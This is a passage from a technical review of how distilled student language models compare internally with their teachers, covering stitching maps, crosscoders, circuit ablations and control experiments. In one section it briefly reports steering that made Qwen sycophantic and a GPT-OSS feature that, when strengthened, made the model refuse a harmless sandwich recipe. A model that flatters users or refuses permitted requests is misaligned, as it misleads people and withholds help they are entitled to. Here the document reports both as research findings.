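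Some researchers use nonlinear maps, which are more flexible still. *BridgeKV* (2026) has Llama 3.1 8B read a document and Llama 3.2 1B, which was trained partly on the larger model's outputs, write the answer. The map converts the keys and values that the larger model's attention layers store for each token. On questions about stories, the answers scored 64.4 out of 100 for overlap with reference answers with a linear map, 64.8 with a small neural network, and 67.0 with a linear map plus a small nonlinear correction. The last result suggests that the relation between the two models is not entirely linear. But the aim was to make the combination work, and the map's own computation may account for some of the improvement.

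### Small and large models of one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched three pairs of models in both directions. Neither model in a pair was distilled from the other, although Google had distilled both Gemma models from a larger one.

They chose a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the larger model's layer that matched it best by SVCCA. Then they trained an upward map $T_\uparrow$ and a downward map $T_\downarrow$ together. For the two models' hidden states $h_A$ and $h_B$ on the same token, the loss is

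$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L={}&\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),h_B\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),h_A\big)\\&+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow T_\uparrow(h_A),h_A\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow T_\downarrow(h_B),h_B\big)\end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The last two terms, with $\alpha=1$, encourage each map to undo the other. The training set was 180,000 samples of web text. Because the loss compares hidden states and ignores next-token predictions, the maps had little opportunity to exploit quirks in the later layers.

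| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

The figures are next-token losses, and the percentages compare each stitched model with the model that finishes the computation. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched losses as close to the originals, which is fair for GPT-2 but generous for Gemma. Stitching the 2B model into the 9B raised the loss by 0.92, so the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.5 on average.

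They also conclude that the weaker model limits the stitched model's performance. This fits the GPT-2 result, where the small model's hidden states gave almost the same loss in the medium model's later layers as in the small model's own later layers. It does not explain the Pythia and Gemma results, where the stitched models did worse than either original. In these pairs, the linear map must have lost information, or the two models must split their computation differently between early and late layers.

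Mapping the 9B model's hidden states at one layer down to the 2B model's width of 2,304 dimensions and back up raised the 9B model's loss by only 13 per cent. This shows mainly that 2,304 dimensions can hold most of what the 9B model needs at that layer. It is weaker evidence that the two models are similar than it may appear, because the 2B model's layers never process the converted vectors.

### Moving sparse autoencoders to a larger model

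A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary with many more entries than the hidden state has dimensions. Its encoder decides which features fire and how strongly, and its decoder has one vector for each feature:

$$f(x)=\sigma(xW_e+b_e),\qquad \hat x=f(x)W_d+b_d$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something interpretable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

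With the two maps, a sparse autoencoder for a small model can also process a large one. Map the large model's hidden state down, apply the sparse autoencoder, and map the result back up. All the maps are affine, so Chen and colleagues could fold them into the weights, which gives a new sparse autoencoder for the large model:

$$W_e'=P_\downarrow W_e,\quad b_e'=b_\downarrow W_e+b_e,\quad W_d'=W_dP_\uparrow,\quad b_d'=b_dP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow$$

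Without further training, the transferred versions performed better than random but still poorly. The share of variance they failed to explain rose from 0.21 in Gemma 2B to 0.42 in Gemma 9B, and from 0.17 to 0.52 in the Pythia pair. One reason is that the new encoder and decoder can use only as many independent directions as the small model has dimensions, so they miss whatever the large model represents outside that subspace.

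The transferred weights were more useful as a starting point for training. For Pythia-160M, a sparse autoencoder that started from them reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than one that started from random weights. Training the maps took about 1 per cent as much computation as training a sparse autoencoder. However, these savings assume that the small model's sparse autoencoder already exists. By Chen and colleagues' figures, training it takes about two thirds as much computation as training the large model's from scratch, so a developer who needs only the large one would use more computation in total.

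### Probes and steering vectors

Single vectors transferred better than whole dictionaries. In the Pythia pair, Chen and colleagues mapped the 160M model's hidden states into the 70M model's space and applied linear probes trained on the 70M model. On average across eight classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the 160M model. Probes that used only a few sparse autoencoder features also did much better than chance on most datasets, but they did badly on the programming language and human language datasets until the probes were retrained.

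A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma answer English prompts in another language, and moved them between the 2B and 9B models. The table gives the percentage of 163 responses that were in the target language.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
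|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |

German transferred almost perfectly and Czech hardly at all. Languages more common in web text tended to transfer better, perhaps because the maps' training data contained more of them. The 9B model responded well to the 2B model's French vector but poorly to its own, which shows that a failure to steer can come from the vector rather than the model. Vectors for other instructions, such as the format of an answer, transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they trained the maps on ordinary web text, which lacks the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

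These experiments cover only pairs of models from the same family, with the same tokeniser. A distilled student and its teacher often meet both conditions, but the success of these maps does not show that they would work between unrelated models.

### Structural and semantic features

To find out which features transferred well, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its structure but changing its meaning. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They called a feature structural if it fired on the original sentence and all five rewrites, and semantic otherwise. A feature that responds to the last comma in a list is structural, while one that responds to food is semantic. They then measured how well each feature's contribution to next-token prediction in GPT-2 small correlated with its contribution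 in GPT-2 medium after the transfer.

Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra width to represent increasingly specific meanings, while the dimensions that handle the structure of language stay similar. If so, a narrow student model would be most likely to lose fine distinctions of meaning.

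A simpler possible explanation is that structural features are probably more common, and the maps should reproduce common features more accurately than rare ones because they minimise average squared error. Comparing structural and semantic features that fire equally often would help separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their classification is noisy.

### One dictionary for two models

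A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' hidden states for a token and produces one list of feature activations. Each model has its own decoder, which must reconstruct that model's hidden state from the shared list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e^{A}h_A+W_e^{B}h_B+b\big),\qquad \hat h_m=W_d^{m}f+b_m\quad\text{for } m=A,B$$

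ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two models can have different widths, because only the list of activations has to be common to both. In the original design, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m}\lVert \hat h_m-h_m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k\big(\lVert d_k^{A}\rVert+\lVert d_k^{B}\rVert\big)$$

where $d_k^m$ is the decoder vector of feature $k$ in model $m$. The second term keeps the number of active features low, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

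The decoder vectors show how much each model uses a feature. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model B, its decoder vector in A should shrink towards zero. The normalised relative norm expresses this as a share:

$$\mathrm{NRN}_k=\frac{\lVert d_k^{B}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{A}\rVert_1+\lVert d_k^{B}\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A feature with a score near 0.5 is shared, one near 0 belongs to A, and one near 1 belongs to B.

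### Distilled reasoning models and their base models

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) applied this method to the 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. DeepSeek made these models by training Qwen models on text written by its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Baek and Tegmark compared each distilled model with the Qwen model it started from, not with DeepSeek-R1, so their results show what training changed but not whether the distilled model's internal representations became more like DeepSeek-R1's.

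Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and was trained on hidden states from halfway through the models' layers. The training data was 400 million tokens, half from DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces and half from general text. Most features were shared between the models. The features most specific to the students included a self-reflection feature, which fires where the model flags a possible error, often near the word "wait", and a verification feature, which fires where it checks an answer. Adding one feature's vector to a student's hidden states could make it reason at great length about "What is 5-1?", while adding another's made its reasoning shorter.

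Baek and Tegmark also removed features that fired on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and had a score above 0.5. The students' raw scores for those words fell sharply, while the base models' hardly changed. Baek and Tegmark take this as evidence that the features cause reasoning in the students but have little effect in the base models. But a feature with a score above 0.5 has a smaller decoder vector in the base model, so removing it was likely to have less effect there anyway.

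The average score was highest for the 14B student, which may mean that larger students develop more features of their own. This is weak evidence because there was only one crosscoder for each size. The average would also rise if the 14B student had longer hidden-state vectors than its base model.

It is also uncertain whether a "self-reflection" feature detects self-reflection. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few tokens associated with supposed reasoning features. Between 45 and 90 per cent of those features fired, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A feature that fires near "wait" may therefore detect only the word. Baek and Tegmark accept this explanation for similar features in the base models, but argue that steering and removal experiments show that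 the features play a deeper role in the student models.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder to find features that influence the use of "wait" in an 8B student based on Llama. Like Baek and Tegmark's study, it is limited because it compared the student with its base model and not with DeepSeek-R1.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Baek and Tegmark's training loss can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

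The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and contributes a vector of length $c$ to a model's hidden state. Training gives the crosscoder a decoder vector in the same direction, with the length $w$ that minimizes $(c-w)^2+\lambda w$. This length is $w=c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of length 1 in the student gives a decoder vector of length 0.8, but a contribution of length 0.1 in the base model gives one of length zero. The feature's score is then exactly 1, although both models have the feature.

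The second is latent decoupling. The crosscoder may represent one shared concept with two features, one for each model, that fire on the same inputs. The penalty adds up the lengths of the decoder vectors, so two separate features receive the same penalty as one shared feature.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B by measuring how well a supposedly exclusive feature could explain the other model's hidden states. Most of the 3,176 features that the original design marked as exclusive to the chat model failed the test. A newer design, BatchTopK, greatly reduced both problems. It has no penalty on decoder length and keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch, so two features for one concept use up two places instead of one.

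Even the better crosscoder design missed much of the difference between the models. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's reconstructed features with the chat model's, the gap between the two models' predictions narrowed by 59 per cent over full responses. Swapping only the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct narrowed the gap by slightly more than that.

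### Models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to unrelated models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was distilled from a model other than GPT-OSS.

The models in each pair have different tokenisers, so the first task was to match their hidden states. One tokeniser might keep "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The matching procedure extends whichever piece of text is shorter until the two agree, then takes the hidden state of the last token on each side, here "1989" and "9". It worked on more than 99 per cent of test passages. Most failures involved unusual characters such as emoji and curly quotation marks.

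Standard crosscoders tend to favour shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the loss more. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5 per cent of the 131,072 features for each model and left 90 per cent shared. A reserved feature has a decoder vector in only one model. In tests on artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than the standard design did, but it generally produced more false positives too.

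They used steering to check the results. They translated a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen through the shared features, and it made Qwen similarly sycophantic, which suggests that the shared part of the dictionary aligned the two models. They also steered the reserved features. In GPT-OSS, one feature controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In the DeepSeek student, another controlled alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

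Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a feature was exclusive to one model by using a stitching map to carry its vector into the other model, steering both models, and having a language model rate how similar the effects were. The main features all received the top score for exclusivity. But a vector can also fail to transfer because the map is poor. Gemma 2B's vector for Greek hardly worked in the 9B model, although the 9B model's own Greek vector worked 87 per cent of the time. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive feature's direction has no linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept differently.

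Most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs. The broad feature for Communist Party alignment in Qwen appeared in all five crosscoders, while some narrower features appeared in only two or three. The number of reserved features can't show which of two students is closer to a teacher, because it is fixed in advance, and even two identical models would each have 5 per cent of the features reserved for them.

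### Including the teacher

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also included the teacher in the crosscoder. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way with three different teachers, in separate runs. For each run, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher.

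Two of the teachers had 7 billion parameters and a width of 3,584, while the student's width was 1,536. A vector of a given Euclidean length tends to have a larger sum of absolute values when it has more entries, so the usual score would be biased towards the wider model. Yu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each sum by the square root of the model's width. Without the correction, in a two-model comparison, the teacher's share of a feature that the student and a 7B teacher used equally would typically be 0.60 instead of 0.50.

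| Teacher | Features with over half their weight in the teacher | Frequent features whose firing rate changed by less than 20% | Share of the teacher's accuracy lead the student gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL, 1.5B | 0 | 98.2% | 80% |
| Skywork, 7B | 42 | 99.6% | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 30 | 99.4% | 9% |

The student did not acquire the features that belonged mainly to the 7B teachers. Its share of their weight was 0.19 both before and after distillation. It also gained no features of its own. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly changed how often the student used features it already shared with the teacher. For example, after distillation from the JustRL teacher, a feature for "Wait" fired 35 per cent less often in the student. The same feature fired 34 per cent less often in the teacher than in the original student.

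The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. The JustRL teacher was a further-trained copy of the student, so it had no features of its own for the student to learn. The third teacher barely changed the student's predictions, so the student had little chance to learn new features from it. Only the Skywork run had both a larger teacher and a substantial improvement. The crosscoders also left about a quarter of the variation in the 7B teachers' hidden states unexplained, and some of the teachers' own features may be in that unexplained part.

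The result may also be specific to this kind of distillation. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used three-model crosscoders to compare a base model with two versions of it, one fine-tuned on written solutions and one trained by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned version had many features of its own, and the reinforcement-learning version had far fewer. According to Yu and colleagues, a separate, stronger model had written the solutions, which makes the fine-tuning a form of hard distillation. But when they fine-tuned a Qwen3 student on 704 of its own teacher's solutions, it gained no new features. The two experiments used different data and models, so they don't show whether a student needs more text, or text from a less familiar source, to develop new features.

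## What intervention experiments show about distilled students

A crosscoder can show that a student has a feature, but not whether the student relies on it for a task. Intervention experiments test this by changing something and measuring the effect on the output. Some ablate a component, replacing its activity with uninformative values. Others change the input in a controlled way and check whether teacher and student respond alike.

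### How DistilGPT-2 continues a list of numbers

Haskins and Adams gave GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 prompts such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2" and had them supply the next number. They scored each model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. GPT-2 averaged 6.11 and DistilGPT-2 3.75. GPT-2 therefore gave the correct number about 450 times the probability of the last number in the prompt, and DistilGPT-2 about 43 times.

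To find the circuit for this task, they ablated attention heads and MLPs (the blocks in each layer that transform each token's hidden state separately) one at a time. They replaced each component's activity with its average on prompts with the numbers scrambled, and kept every component whose ablation lowered the logit difference by at least 20 per cent. They then used path patching, which cuts the signal along one connection and leaves the component's other connections working, to find which connections mattered.

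Ablating everything outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by only 19 per cent in the teacher and 20 per cent in the student. Ablating only the circuit reduced it to below zero in both. The circuits therefore account for most of the behaviour.

Haskins and Adams compared the heads by hand, using their attention patterns. In the table, L4-H4 means head 4 in layer 4, counting from zero. The last two columns show the percentages as logits.

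| Role of the head | Teacher | Student | Drop in teacher | Drop in student | Teacher, logits | Student, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | L1-H5 | none | 28% | – | 1.7 | – |
| Detects the numbers | L4-H4 | L2-H4 | 33.18% | 87.73% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moves them to the last token | L7-H11 | L3-H11 | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Computes the next number | L9-H1 | L4-H1 | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

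The student kept three of the four heads. It also seems to have merged two of the teacher's MLPs, in layers 9 and 10, into its own MLP in layer 4, whose activity resembles both (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69). Another teacher MLP, in layer 8, pushed the output slightly towards the wrong answer, and the student has no clear counterpart to it, so losing a component can help.

Other tests support the roles in the table and show that the student's head is more specialised than the teacher's. The student's L4-H1 promoted the correct next number into its top five tokens in 97 per cent of examples, compared with 87 per cent for the teacher's L9-H1. It promoted the last number in the prompt in only 4 per cent of examples, compared with 59 per cent for the teacher's head.

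Haskins and Adams conclude that the student depends more on single heads because it has fewer backups. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the student starts from a lower logit difference. Ablating the head that moves the numbers lowers the logit difference by almost the same number of logits in both models. The student still depends more on the other two heads, but by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 in logits, compared with more than 2 in percentages.

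### Heads that the student may have inherited

All three surviving heads have the same number in both models (4, 11 and 1). Head numbers are arbitrary, so if a student had developed these heads independently, the chance of all three matching would be 1 in 1,728. A simpler explanation is that DistilGPT-2 began training with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, so it probably started with these heads and kept them. The lost head is in layer 1, which may not have been copied.

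Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the two models on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 32. DistilGPT-2 was right 87 per cent of the time and GPT-2 94 per cent. The attention patterns of the teacher's L9-H1 and the student's L4-H1 had an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say the student actively remapped the head to a lower layer. But these are the same two heads as in the number sequences, so here too the developers' copying may have moved the head before distillation began.

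A copied head may stop working. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom handed the salt to" with "Anna". GPT-2 uses name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Two of the main ones are in layer 9, so DistilGPT-2 probably started with copies of them. However, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no head in DistilGPT-2 that copied the name in this way. DistilGPT-2 chose the right name in 35.2 per cent of cases and GPT-2 in 94.8 per cent. Guessing between the two names would give 50 per cent, so the student's errors were systematic.

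Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that distillation preserves a circuit if its critical steps fit within the student's depth. This is plausible, since the name movers depend on a chain of earlier heads, several of them in layers 7 and 8. But with two tasks and one pair of models, we can't tell whether a circuit's survival depends on its length or on which layers were copied.

### BERT and Llama

Haskins and Adams repeated parts of the study with two more teacher-student pairs. One was BERT and its student DistilBERT, which has 6 layers instead of 12. The other was Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by cutting the Llama model from 32 layers to 16 and training it to match the original's outputs on 94 billion tokens. They ablated each component in turn, and the table gives the average fall in logit difference.

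| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% |

Ablating any one of eight components in Minitron caused a drop of at least 20 per cent, compared with two in Llama. Ablating the number-detecting head left DistilBERT unable to do the task but reduced BERT's logit difference by only 7 per cent. Like DistilGPT-2, DistilBERT had no counterpart to the head that detects similar items. The last MLP was an exception, as ablating it caused a 77 per cent drop in BERT and only a 5 per cent drop in DistilBERT. The two MLPs' activity was very similar, so similar activity doesn't guarantee similar importance.

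The overall pattern is consistent, but each student has half as many layers as its teacher. If the same work is spread over half as many components, each should matter about twice as much, even without distillation. The GPT-2 pair clearly exceeds that factor, and the other two exceed it only slightly. Haskins and Adams also take the results as support for their view that students are less robust to unfamiliar inputs, but they disabled components rather than testing such inputs.

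### The alignment score, step by step

Comparing circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose a score from three automatic steps.

The calculation begins with the influence of each component $c$ in model $m$. This is the fall in the average logit difference $\bar\Delta$ when they ablate the component, divided by the largest fall that any component in the same model causes:

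$$I_m(c)=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \bar\Delta(m)-\bar\Delta(m\setminus c)\big)}{\max_{c'}\max\big(0,\ \bar\Delta(m)-\bar\Delta(m\setminus c')\big)}$$

Here $m\setminus c$ is the model without component $c$. The most important component always has an influence of 1, and one that makes no difference has 0.

The method then pairs each teacher component $c_T$ with the most similar student component of the same type, $\pi(c_T)$. For heads, the similarity $S$ is the cosine between the two heads' average activations. For MLPs, it is the average absolute cosine between the two MLPs' three leading principal components. Several teacher components may be paired with the same student component.

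Finally, the score averages similarity times agreement in influence over all $n_T$ teacher components:

$$A=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{c_T} S\big(c_T,\pi(c_T)\big)\,\Big(1-\big|I_T(c_T)-I_S(\pi(c_T))\big|\Big)$$

For example, suppose a teacher head has an influence of 0.5, its partner in the student has an influence of 1, and the similarity between the two heads is 0.9. The pair contributes $0.9\times(1-0.5)=0.45$.

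| Models | Number sequences | Number words | Indirect objects | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.98 | – | – | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | – |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT (not teacher and student) | 0.77 | – | – | – |

Haskins and Adams recommend computing the score for every candidate student on the tasks it will be used for. If two students are about equally accurate, they advise choosing the one with the higher score and reporting the average drop under ablation alongside that score. For large models, they suggest matching only the most influential components to save computation.

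### How far to trust the score

The matching step uses cosine similarity, which compares vectors coordinate by coordinate. It could be computed here because every student had the same width as its teacher. The score is undefined when the widths differ, and it has no clear meaning when the two models' axes are unrelated. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, reject cosine similarity between networks for both reasons and compare heads by CKA instead.

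A student built from its teacher's layers starts with the teacher's axes and with components that exactly match the teacher's. DistilGPT-2 and Minitron began this way, and they belong to the two highest-scoring pairs. Their high scores may therefore reflect how much of the teacher remained after training rather than how much the student learned from it. Haskins and Adams describe DistilBERT's training data and loss but not its starting weights.

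The score of 0.77 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT is also hard to interpret. Agreement in influence can't exceed 1, so the average similarity must be at least 0.77, but two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Haskins and Adams attribute the pair's lower score to the difference in architecture, but they don't explain why two models with unrelated axes score so high. Until someone does, 0.89 should count as moderately above the 0.77 baseline, not close to perfect.

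The average also gives every component the same weight, however little it matters for the task. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. If a student matched 152 of these perfectly and had nothing resembling the four heads in the first table, it would still score 0.97. This may explain why DistilGPT-2 scores 0.92 on indirect objects, a task it fails. It also scores 0.94 on sequences of number words, although its average logit difference there is −1.64, compared with 3.81 for GPT-2. Haskins and Adams take such cases as evidence that performance is a poor guide to internal similarity, but the results could equally mean that the score barely responds to the few components that matter. Their shortcut of matching only the most influential components would reduce this problem, so it may be better than the full version.

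Dividing by the largest drop also prevents the score from detecting a general increase in the student's dependence on single components. If every ablation caused exactly twice as large a drop in the student as in the teacher, their influences would still match. This is a good reason to follow the advice to report the average drop separately.

Haskins and Adams tested the score by adding random noise to DistilGPT-2's activations. The score fell as the noise increased and levelled off at about 0.2. It can therefore detect damage, but choosing between two working students requires finer distinctions. They also tried other ways of normalising influence and matching components. The order of the three teacher–student pairs never changed, but the score for the GPT-2 pair ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. The standard version gave 0.865 on the 100 examples in this test and 0.945 on the 384 in the main comparison.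 Scores are therefore comparable only if researchers compute them in the same way on the same examples.

Number sequences are the only task on which all three pairs were scored, and each pair has a different teacher. Haskins and Adams recommend applying the score to several students of one teacher, but no experiment did this.

### Shared responses to changed inputs

*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, a 2023 workshop paper by Wu, Lubana and colleagues, compares models without matching their components. It defines knowledge by how a model responds when one property of the input changes. If a classifier still labels a photograph "cow" after someone replaces the grass with sand, its output does not depend on the background. In this sense, a student has acquired its teacher's knowledge if the two models respond alike to all such changes.

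Formally, let $z$ be a list of properties and $g(z)$ the input that has them. A model $f$ uses the set of properties $I$ on that input if

$$f(g(z'))=f(g(z))\quad\text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I=z_I$$

In words, the output stays the same however the other properties change.

Wu and colleagues built images with three cues to the correct label: an ordinary photograph, a picture of a piece of clothing, and a patch of random pixels whose position depended on the label. A training set could include one, two or all three of the cues, which gives seven possible sets. They paired each teacher training set with each student training set, for 49 combinations. They then tested the students on all seven kinds of image and repeated the whole experiment with three distillation losses.

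Standard distillation, which matches the teacher's outputs, favoured the simplest cue. When the patch was in both training sets, students learned it almost perfectly and made little use of the photograph, faithfully reproducing their teachers' bias. But students could also learn a cue that their teacher had never seen. Suppose a teacher has learned only the patch, and the student's images contain both the patch and the clothing. The teacher uses the patch to label the images correctly, and the student can learn to predict those labels from the clothing too. The two models then agree on the training images while relying on partly different cues.

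Jacobian matching adds a penalty for differences in how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in each pixel. Its effects were mostly small. Students trained with it were less likely to learn cues found only in their own data and somewhat more likely to learn cues that only the teacher had seen. The KL divergence between teacher and student fell when their training sets had the same cues and rose when the sets differed.

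Contrastive distillation trains the student so that a small extra network can match a given teacher vector to the student vector for the same image, taken from the layer before the output. It produced the lowest KL divergence of the three methods and strongly reduced learning of the patch. However, students learned more slowly, and Wu and colleagues report a loss of accuracy of around 40 per cent, which they think longer training might remove.

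They also tested standard distillation on strings of bits with a small transformer. The teacher had learned a difficult rule, and the student's data contained an easy shortcut to the same answer. Students learned the difficult rule unless the shortcut worked in every example, but they took longer when it worked more often. A developer who wants a student to learn the teacher's method should therefore include examples where the likely shortcuts fail.

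In the image experiments, student and teacher had the same architecture, so the results provide little evidence about what a smaller student would lose. The definition also concerns outputs, not hidden states.

### A same-size model without the teacher

To attribute a similarity to distillation, researchers need to compare the student with a matching model trained without the teacher's outputs. Neither Haskins and Adams nor Faumi and Sumanathilaka include such a model, so they can't separate the effects of distillation from those of halving the depth.

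For DistilGPT-2, the control would be a six-layer model that starts from the same copied layers and trains only on the true next tokens. To measure the effect of copying, two more six-layer models would start from random weights, one trained with the teacher's outputs and one without. Suppose the models with copied layers scored 0.95 for similarity to GPT-2 with the teacher's outputs and 0.94 without, while those with random starting weights scored 0.85 and 0.80. Most of DistilGPT-2's similarity would then come from the copied layers.

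In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 12B on a million web texts and distilled it into Pythia 1.4B on the same texts. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of Pythia 1.4B without the teacher. They then counted the texts that each model could continue word for word. The student had memorised 706 texts, and both the teacher and the control had also memorised 676 of them. This suggests that a model of the student's size tends to memorise those 676 texts even without a teacher. Without the control, the student would seem to have inherited them. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the control had not.

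### How much agreement comes from the teacher

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025, revised 2026), Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis applied controls on a much larger scale, training more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. One control learned only from the correct answers. Another used the distillation loss with a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability, to separate the effect of softer targets from that of the teacher's knowledge.

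Most of their students had the teacher's architecture, but some were smaller. Their language teacher, Nano-GPT, predicts Shakespeare one character at a time and has a width of 384. The student, Pico-GPT, has the same depth and half the width. The table shows how often the student's top prediction matched one teacher's, and each row is an average over ten students.

| What the student learned from | Predictions that match the teacher's |
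|---|---|
| Correct characters only | 74.8% |
| Fake teacher, 10% of the loss | 74.8% |
| Real teacher, 10% of the loss | 75.3% |
| Real teacher, 50% of the loss | 77.4% |
| Real teacher, 90% of the loss | 78.6% |

Distillation accounts for only 3.8 of the 78.6 points. In one image experiment it had almost no effect. A smaller student disagreed with its teacher on 49.7 per cent of images after distillation and 49.8 per cent without it. That teacher had classified 99.98 per cent of its training images correctly and with high confidence, so its outputs gave the student little information beyond the labels.

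In several image and audio experiments, the fake teacher produced the most accurate students. Higher accuracy after distillation is therefore weak evidence that a student has learned anything specific to its teacher.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that when students did become more like their teacher, they copied its mistakes disproportionately. For the teacher in the table, distillation raised Pico-GPT's agreement by at most 1.85 points where the teacher was right and 6.32 points where it was wrong, compared with the best control. The researchers attribute this to the loss, which raises the student's probability for any wrong answer to which the teacher assigns a high probability. Part of the asymmetry may arise simply because a competent control often already gives the same answer where the teacher is right, which leaves less room for agreement to grow.

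A planted error gives clearer evidence that a student can acquire a specific habit from its teacher. A Nano-GPT teacher was trained on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". On prompts from normal text, students that learned mainly from this teacher wrote "tha" 436 times on average, compared with 106 times for the control without a teacher.

All these results concern outputs, and Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would miss the reuse of internal features. The closest internal evidence comes from Wadhwa and colleagues, who trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on an 8-billion-parameter teacher's answers in an object-tracking task. The average CKA between matched heads was 0.37 before this training and 0.41 after, so most of the similarity they measured was already there.
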